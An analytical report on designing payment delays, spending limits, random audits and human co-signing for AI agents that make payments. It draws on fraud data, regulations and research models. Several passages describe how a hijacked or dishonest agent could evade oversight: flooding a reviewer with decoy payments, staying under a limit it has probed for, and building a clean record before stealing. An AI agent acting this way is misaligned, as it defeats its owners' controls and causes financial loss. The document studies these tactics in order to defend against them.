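Singapore's hold works much like the one-hour delay in the worked example, except that the person who can cancel the payment is often the person the scammer has deceived. Victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. The 24-hour hold is meant to give them time to reconsider. When an agent acts on a forged invoice, the office manager has not yet been deceived and may spot the fraud more easily.

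A thief could also avoid the fixed trigger by taking exactly half of a S$60,000 account one day and the rest a day later. The first payment would not cause a hold, and the remaining S$30,000 would be below the S$50,000 minimum, although the bank's other fraud checks might still catch the second payment. Singapore Law Watch's *Scam, fraud claims against digital banks in S'pore on the rise* quotes an honest customer who planned to avoid the rule by splitting transfers over several days and keeping them below the threshold.

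### What happened to fraud losses

Neither country's published figures isolate the effect of the holds.

In Britain, losses to scams in which victims send the money themselves fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, across the country's main instant payment system. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports this result from an independent review, which attributes the fall to a separate rule that since 7 October 2024 has required firms to refund eligible victims. Firms gained the power to delay payments only 23 days later, so comparing losses before and after that month can't separate the effects of the two rules. Having to refund victims may also lead firms to delay payments more often, in which case the rules work partly together.

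Banks dispute whether losses fell. Seers reports in *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect* that figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, show a 19% rise in 2025, to £576.4 million. UK Finance attributes the difference partly to victims who take months or years to realise they were scammed, so figures based on the date of payment miss recent scams. Victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments. A delay of four business days won't help a victim who goes on trusting the scammer for months.

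Singapore's losses fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, to about S$410.6 million. Most cases were too small to trigger the new hold, which can apply only when more than S$25,000 leaves an account within a day. In 78% of cases, the victim lost less than S$10,000.

The figures for phishing, in which scammers trick people into revealing their bank details, are more suggestive. Cases fell by 18%, while the average loss fell from about S$8,000 to S$3,100. Holds on accounts that somebody is emptying would produce this pattern, but so could other measures, such as Money Lock, a service that blocks digital withdrawals. Savings in Money Lock almost doubled in the year to May 2026, according to *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026* (Chia, 2026). Chia, who heads Singapore's central bank, says cooling periods "remain useful" but doesn't estimate how much money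 they save.

The trend was much worse for companies, whose losses to scammers posing as suppliers, clients or managers almost tripled, from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million. An agent that pays invoices faces the same kind of fraud, but Singapore's hold covers only personal accounts.

### Watching hundreds of payments

The chance of stopping a bad payment during a delay is the product of four shares:

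*q* = *f* × *s* × *j* × *c*.

Here *f* is the share of bad payments that a person or program flags, *s* is the share of those flagged payments that a person sees in time, *j* is the share of the payments seen in time that the person recognises as bad, and *c* is the share of attempted cancellations that take effect. If any of the four is zero, the delay stops no bad payments.

An agent mostly affects the first share. If it queues 300 payments in an eight-hour day, an office manager who did nothing else would have 96 seconds for each one, and would probably stop reading them after a few days.

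Software can shorten the list. If it flags 80% of bad payments and 1% of good ones, and one payment in 500 is bad, the manager gets three or four alerts a day. About one in seven is a bad payment. The manager can give each alert ten minutes, enough time to look up an order and phone a supplier.

If the manager sees 90% of the alerts in time, recognises 70% of the bad payments among them and can always cancel, the delay stops about 50% of bad payments. Improving one step at a time gives the following results. All the figures are invented.

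| Change | Bad payments stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The manager sees every alert in time | 56% |
| Software flags 95% of bad payments | 60% |
| The manager recognises 90% of the bad payments seen | 65% |

A longer delay helps only by letting the manager see more alerts in time. Once the manager sees most of them in time, the company gains more from a clearer screen or better software than from a longer delay.

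In May and June 2026, police and five banks in Singapore used software to help find and warn customers targeted by scams. The Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026) reports that they alerted more than 3,300 people and disrupted more than 600 scams, or about one for every five or six people alerted. The police estimate that this prevented over S$38 million in losses, though nobody can know how much more the victims would have sent. The result supports using software to choose whom to warn and people to decide what to do.

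False alarms limit how widely a bank can use delays. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) explains that a threshold below S$50,000 could have caused too many. Even so, Gan (2026), who chairs the central bank, says in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* that a substantial number of the payments banks flag are legitimate. The reply does not give a rate.

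A company could let software cancel payments too. A key that can only cancel is much safer to give to a program than one that can pay, because someone who steals it can block payments but can't take money. The company would still have to deal with good payments the software blocked. A milder option is to let the software extend the delay. A strange payment queued at 2:05 a.m. would then wait until the manager arrived, while familiar ones went out after an hour.

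An attacker could also hide a harmful payment in a long queue. To use up the manager's attention, a hijacked agent could queue 200 payments that look odd but are harmless, then add the harmful one. The company should limit how many payments an agent can have waiting at once. This limit matters most with the Delay module, where cancelling a payment also cancels every payment ahead of it.

### When the repair has to wait

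Three years before Proposal 289, Compound's delay had made a loss worse. On 29 September 2021, a change called Proposal 62 took effect and began giving some users far more COMP than they had earned. Compound reported the problem within hours, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). But nobody could switch off the payouts, and any change to the code had to go through a seven-day process, according to a statement by Compound's founder quoted in NewsBTC's *Compound Finance Suffers Bug*.

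Proposal 63 would have paused the payouts, but it was cancelled on 6 October. Proposal 64, which fixed the bug, passed by 1,037,107 votes to none and took effect on 8 October, according to Compound. By 3 October, Compound had lost 354,000 COMP. Users had returned 117,000, leaving a loss of about $74 million, according to CoinMarketCap's *Compound's $150M Bug Fixed but Two-Day Wait Remains*.

The waiting period had already failed once by then. Proposal 62 had passed through the same process, and although anyone could read its code, nobody had stopped it. A payment to the wrong address is easier to spot than a bug in a software update, so delays probably protect payments better than they protect updates.

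After the bug, Tally, which makes software for this kind of voting, described two remedies: letting a small group bypass the delay in an emergency, or giving urgent proposals a shorter delay but requiring more votes. The second option suits a company's payments well. A payment that normally needs one signature and a day's wait could go out at once with two signatures. The second signature replaces the time for objections, so an attacker can't speed up a payment just by calling it urgent.

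If someone at Compound could have halted the payouts on 29 September, users would have had to wait for their rewards, but most of the $74 million would probably not have been paid out.

For ordinary payments the costs are smaller but more frequent. Singapore's banks advise customers to plan share purchases in advance, because a held transfer can lead to fees. A customer who can't wait has to verify the payment with the bank, for example by phone or at a branch. Customers can't avoid the hold by approving a payee beforehand. British firms must tell the payer about a delay and are liable for any interest or charges it causes, according to Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024). This gives firms a reason to hold only payments they suspect. A company could similarly charge late fees to the budget of the team that sets the delay.

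### Records that would show whether delays work

Banks already have most of the data needed to measure the effect of a hold. For every held payment, they could publish the amount, the length of the hold, whether the customer cancelled and whether the payment proved fraudulent. They would also have to count the fraudulent payments that went out after the hold ended, because otherwise they could report the money saved but not the share of bad payments stopped.

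Singapore's rule protects only accounts with at least S$50,000, so researchers could compare accounts just above that minimum with accounts just below it. Customers in the two groups should be similar and face the same scams, which makes this a fairer comparison than total losses before and after the rule. If losses after an account starts to drain are clearly lower just above the minimum, the hold is a likely reason. The researchers would need to check that customers weren't moving money to stay below the minimum.

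Anyone can use blockchain records to count how many timelocked payments people have cancelled and measure how long each cancellation took. The records don't include the reasons, so researchers would have to ask the projects which cancelled payments were attacks and which were mistakes or changes of plan.

Companies could test a delay on agents' payments much as proposed for co-signers, by planting harmless test payments in the queue, but at random hours of the day and night. They would then measure how long after each alert someone cancels the payment. If nearly all the cancellations come within 40 minutes, an hour's delay is long enough, and any test payments that still get through suggest poor alerts or poor judgement. If many come at nine the next morning, the company needs to hold payments overnight or pay someone to watch the queue.

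## Where should the limit be set?

A company that knows how often its reviewers catch bad payments can estimate which payments are worth reviewing. If a payment of size *x* is bad with probability *p*, and a reviewer catches a bad payment with probability *d*, a review saves *p* × *d* × *x* on average. When each review costs *c*, it pays for itself if

*p* × *d* × *x* > *c*.

The limit should therefore sit near *c* / (*p* × *d*).

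Suppose a review costs $1 and 1% of an agent's payments are bad. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of bad payments, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the limit should be about $735. If the reviewer catches 89%, as Anthropic's software did, the limit should be about $112. The worse reviewer gets the higher limit because its reviews are worth their cost only for larger payments. These limits are only illustrations, since the catch rates come from coding and the other numbers are invented.

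The reasoning is old. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls it the standard cost-loss model and cites a 1977 paper by Murphy.

A person who sees only payments that software has already approved should have a much higher limit. Anthropic's testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the software allowed. Those six refusals add about 0.6 percentage points to the catch rate across all 1,053 commands. At that rate the break-even is about $17,500, but with only six cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about $8,000 to $48,000.

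### Adding delay and wrongful refusals

A review also makes good payments wait, and the reviewer will refuse some of them. If waiting costs *w*, the reviewer refuses a good payment with probability *f*, and each such refusal costs *g*, the break-even becomes

(*c* + *w* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *g*) / (*p* × *d*).

Suppose waiting costs 50 cents per payment, each reviewer has a 2% chance of refusing a good payment, and each wrongful refusal costs $20 to sort out. The limit then rises from $735 to about $1,390 for the weaker reviewer and from $112 to about $213 for the stronger one.

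Wrongful refusals do more damage if their cost grows with the payment. If each one costs 10% of the payment's value, perhaps because the company loses a discount, the weaker reviewer saves 0.14 cents per dollar reviewed but loses 0.20 cents to wrongful refusals. The company then loses money on that reviewer's work at every payment size, so it needs a better reviewer because raising the limit can't fix the problem.

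The harm from waiting also depends on how many other payments are in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer whose time on one task delays all the tasks behind it, so a task must be riskier to be worth reviewing. In a simple queue with random arrivals and reviews that average six minutes, a request takes an average of 12 minutes to clear, including the wait, when five arrive each hour. When nine arrive each hour, the average rises to an hour.

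### When a lower limit protects less

The formula uses a fixed catch rate, but a lower limit sends the reviewer more requests, and a tired reviewer catches fewer bad payments. If a review still costs $1 and 1% of payments are bad, a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, as in Anthropic's study, raises the break-even amount from about $590 to $2,000.

A stricter limit can therefore protect less money. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 payments a day in random order, ten of $5,000 and 90 of $200, and 1% of the payments of each size are bad. The reviewer catches 17% of the bad payments among the day's first 50 requests and 5% of those after that.

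| Limit | Requests a day | Average loss prevented per day | Review cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | $85 | $10 |
| $100 | 100 | $75 | $100 |

The lower limit costs ten times as much and prevents less, because the reviewer now sees half of the $5,000 payments when tired.

The strength of this effect among real co-signers is uncertain. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary work, where people reviewing AI-written code approved more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments. The reviewers may have learned that the code was good, but the drop in comments suggests they were also looking less closely.

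Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the trade-off using 125 actions by coding agents. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to 20%. When software sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of actions, the share that worked best in that version, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed the fatigue and did not test people, so the simulation shows that more review can be worse, but not at what point that happens in practice.

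It also shows how a low limit could help an attacker. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attacker who put 50 harmless requests ahead of a harmful one succeeded 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the same attack always failed, and the attacker needed more than about 100 harmless requests to ever succeed.

The catch rate depends on the limit, so a company has to estimate it for each limit it considers. It can use past payments to count how many requests each limit would produce, estimate the catch rate at that volume, and choose the limit with the lowest total of losses and review costs.

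The number of available staff shouldn't alone determine the limit. In 2003, the US Defense Department's payment office asked GAO, Congress's audit agency, to relax a rule on vouchers, the documents that support a payment. Agencies could check a random sample of vouchers up to $2,500 but had to examine all larger ones. The office wanted to raise that threshold to $500,000 for many of its vouchers because its small review team could examine only about 1,000 a month. The plan would have covered 53% of the money, compared with 6.5% under the team's existing checks. GAO refused because the threshold seemed to be based on staffing instead of an acceptable level of risk, and because the office's error data couldn't support its estimate of savings (*Payment Processing*, 2003).

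Reviewer fatigue partly supports the payment office's argument, since a limit offers little protection if it produces more requests than people can read. But if the break-even amount is well below the lowest limit the current staff can handle, the company should add reviewers or improve their tools before it lets more payments through without review.

### Payments too small for individual review

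Human review costs too much for the smallest payments. Srivastava and Paul found that the median real agent payment behind their benchmark was $0.007. They assume that a human review costs $1, or 143 times as much. Running their detector on the benchmark's test payments cost $138, including $123 for human reviews, to protect $18. Even at ten cents a review, the total cost exceeded the value of the payments.

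With the detector's accuracy held constant, costs roughly equalled the value of the payments when the median payment was about $0.05, and levelled off at about a fifth of the value for payments of several dollars or more.

That break-even is far below $112 because Srivastava and Paul compare costs with the whole value of the payments, whereas the formula compares them with the losses that a review prevents. Their reviewers also see only the activity that software flags. A company shouldn't spend five cents protecting a five-cent payment that has a 1% chance of being bad, so the practical break-even is higher than theirs.

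Srivastava and Paul's conclusion for very small payments still holds. A person can review the agent once enough evidence has built up, but can't review each payment. If an agent wastes 1% of what it spends and a $20 review of its records would end half of that waste, the review pays for itself over the next $4,000 of spending, or about 570,000 payments at $0.007 each. For payments of a few dollars or more, Srivastava and Paul consider it affordable to review each flagged payment.

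### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts one loss of $50,000 as equal to 500 losses of $100. A company with only $50,000 could survive the small losses if they were spread over several years, but the large one would close it. If one payment in 100,000 is bad and the reviewer catches 13.6% of them, the break-even is about $735,000, so under the formula the agent could send the company's whole balance without a co-signer. The company should first decide how much it could afford to lose, and require a co-signer above that amount even if the formula gives a higher limit.

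Some errors also lead to others. An agent that saves a fraudster's bank details under a supplier's name will send every later payment for that supplier to the same account. If the supplier bills $90 a month, that one error puts $1,080 a year at risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a model of human approval. If errors don't spread and all actions carry the same risk, the cheapest policy is to review either everything or nothing. If errors do spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when a review costs more than the harm from a single error. With illustrative settings, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions when that harm is a third of the review cost, and almost all of them when it is 80% of the cost.

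A limit can also change how likely a payment is to be bad, because attackers will aim just under it. Estimates based on payments from before the limit existed therefore understate the risk of payments just under it. Keeping the limit secret won't help for long, because an agent learns it by seeing which payments go through.

That chance also varies with the payee and the model, as payment tests of different models have shown. The table uses invented risks to show the break-even point for a $1 review.

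| Chance that a payment is bad | Reviewer catches 5% | Reviewer catches 13.6% | Reviewer catches 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, such as a regular supplier | $20,000 | $7,353 | $1,124 |
| 1% | $2,000 | $735 | $112 |
| 5%, such as an unfamiliar seller | $400 | $147 | $22 |

A single limit of $112 would be too strict for the regular supplier and too loose for the unfamiliar seller. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) likewise concludes that, for software that reads financial documents, no single threshold for human review suits every field, because errors in some fields do more harm and reviewers catch some kinds of error better than others.

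### Fixed limits and limits based on past spending

A fixed limit is easy to explain and audit, but it becomes outdated as prices and risks change. Britain is moving away from a fixed limit for contactless cards. According to the FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*, banks with strong fraud controls will be able to set their own limits, partly so they can respond to inflation. The regulator also encourages them to let customers choose a limit or turn contactless payments off.

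A limit can instead be based on each agent's past spending. A $50 payment is unusual for an agent that normally spends pennies but routine for one that buys spare parts. But a new agent has no history, so it needs a fixed limit at first. Srivastava and Paul warn that a patient seller can shift the spending history that the limit depends on.

A limit based on past payments can rise quickly. If the limit is three times the median of an agent's last 30 payments, and the agent normally spends $20 at a time, the limit starts at $60. After 16 payments of $60, the median is $60 and the limit is $180. Sixteen payments of $180 raise it to $540, and 16 of $540 raise it to $1,620. The agent has then spent $12,480 in 48 payments without exceeding its limit. The $2,000 daily cap in the worked scheme would spread these payments over about a week, which gives somebody time to notice.

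A fixed ceiling stops the climb. Srivastava and Paul also suggest comparing each charge with something outside the transaction, such as the seller's advertised price, which the seller can't raise for one agent without raising it for every buyer.

Other designs respond to the last few minutes of activity. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes giving an agent a permission budget that refills steadily. Each request uses more of the budget if the agent has made others recently, including ones the system refused, and this extra amount shrinks over time. An agent stuck in a loop soon exhausts its budget, and further requests go to the owner. Applied to payments, this would slow a burst of spending, but the company would still have to limit how many requests could reach the owner.

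### Limits that rise with a good record

European rules already let payment firms with lower fraud rates skip an extra security check on larger payments. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets these levels for online card payments. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Largest payment without the extra check | Highest fraud rate allowed | Expected fraud on a payment of that size |
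|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

Under the break-even formula, the last column would be constant, because halving the risk should double the limit. The first two rows have similar values there, but the rule for €500 payments is stricter than the formula implies.

An agent could earn a higher limit in a similar way. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes giving an agent more authority only after verified performance over several review periods, and reducing it automatically after a verified incident. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) also reduces trust after one violation, and restores it only when a statistical score passes a threshold such as 0.98. If the score starts with no evidence either way, 49 clean operations would pass that threshold, but an agent that is wrong 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of a run that long. It takes about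 300 clean payments to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the agent's payments are bad, and about 3,000 to show that fewer than 0.1% are. For the reviewer who catches 89%, those results would support limits of about $112 and $1,124.

A dishonest agent, or an attacker who controls one, can first build up a good record with thousands of small honest purchases, which cost the attacker nothing because the principal pays for them. Measuring the record by value makes this harder. An agent with 1,000 good payments of 24 cents and one bad payment of $100 has an error rate of 0.1% by number but 29% by value. The European rules measure fraud by value, as *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* sets out, and count it even if the firm recovers the money.

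Measuring by value doesn't stop an attacker who waits for the higher limit before taking anything. The company should therefore leave the daily cap on total payments unchanged when it raises the limit on single payments. A good record then saves reviewers' time without increasing the total that the agent can send alone in a day.

The record also applies only to one model with one set of instructions and tools, so it should start again when any of these changes. A long record doesn't protect against instructions planted in text the agent reads later. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) describes trading agents whose budgets shrink when software detects a possible prompt injection or can't establish where an instruction came from. A company could cut an agent's limit to zero after such an alert, whatever its record.

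### Random checks below the limit

A company can also review a random share of the payments below the limit, so that an agent can't be sure of avoiding scrutiny by staying under it. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) traces economists' work on such audits back to a 1979 paper by Townsend.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models a principal who announces how often it will audit each kind of claim. A cheater's expected gain is the payment minus the chance of an audit times the penalty. If every claim has the same chance of an audit and carries the same penalty, cheaters choose the largest. To make cheating unprofitable at every size, the principal must check at least a share of payments equal to the payment divided by the penalty. If the penalty is equivalent to losing $1,000, the principal must check 10% of $100 payments, half of $500 payments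 and all $1,000 payments. The limit is then the size at which the principal must check every payment, in this case $1,000.

This calculation assumes that an audit always uncovers cheating. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of cheating, the company would have to check 74% of $100 payments, and even checking every payment wouldn't deter cheating above $136. If the reviewer catches 89%, the company would need to check only 11% of $100 payments.

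The penalty also has to matter to whoever is cheating. A thief with the agent's key can't use it to steal again once the company revokes it, and a dishonest seller loses a customer. Penalties won't stop an agent from misreading an invoice, but random checks still show the company how often such mistakes happen.

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) model an AI system and an auditor that both respond to rewards, which for the AI means training that makes some behaviour more likely. When neither can gain by changing course, the audit rate equals the AI's temptation to misbehave divided by the gap between its reward for behaving and its penalty. Raising the penalty enough to double that gap halves the audit rate but leaves the amount of misbehaviour unchanged, because the auditor has less reason to look. Das and colleagues find instead that higher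 penalties can only help the principal, because their principal commits to the audit rate in advance.

A manager who has checked payments for six months and found nothing wrong will be tempted to stop. The company should therefore have software pick the sample of payments to check, at a rate the manager can't reduce alone.

Random checks can also cost too much. If each review costs $1, checking 1% of 24-cent payments adds about 4% to their cost. Checking 1% of 0.7-cent payments would cost more than the payments themselves, while checking one in 10,000 would add about 1.4%.

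### Who may change the limit

The agent should not be able to raise its own limit or give another agent a looser one. Sikaroudi's software library enforces the second rule by blocking unlimited budgets for helper agents started by an agent that has a limit.

The US government's voucher rules, written for people, show a useful way to divide the power to set a limit. GAO's *Policy and Procedures Manual* (1993) required each agency to choose its own threshold for sampling, based on costs and benefits, but to get outside approval to go above $2,500. A company's directors could similarly set a maximum, and the treasurer could choose a limit below it. The office manager who answers the agent's requests shouldn't be able to raise the limit alone, because a higher limit means less work for them. Software can lower a limit automatically after an incident, but a person should decide whether to restore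 it.

A request for a higher limit should come with evidence. GAO once let the Veterans Administration reimburse up to $35 of training supplies per veteran each term without itemised receipts. GAO's *Request for Decision on Amendment to VA Voucher Payment System* recommended that the agency be ready to show that earlier audits had found few false claims, that it reviewed the $35 limit periodically, and that it had controls on multiple claims for the same veteran. A company could require similar evidence before raising an agent's limit, with the aggregate cap as the control on repeated payments.

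Whoever sets the limit should answer for the payments it lets through. Under GAO's rules, officials who relied in good faith on an authorised sampling plan weren't liable for a bad payment that the sample missed, provided the agency tried to recover the money. Officials who relied on an unauthorised plan risked having to repay the money themselves.
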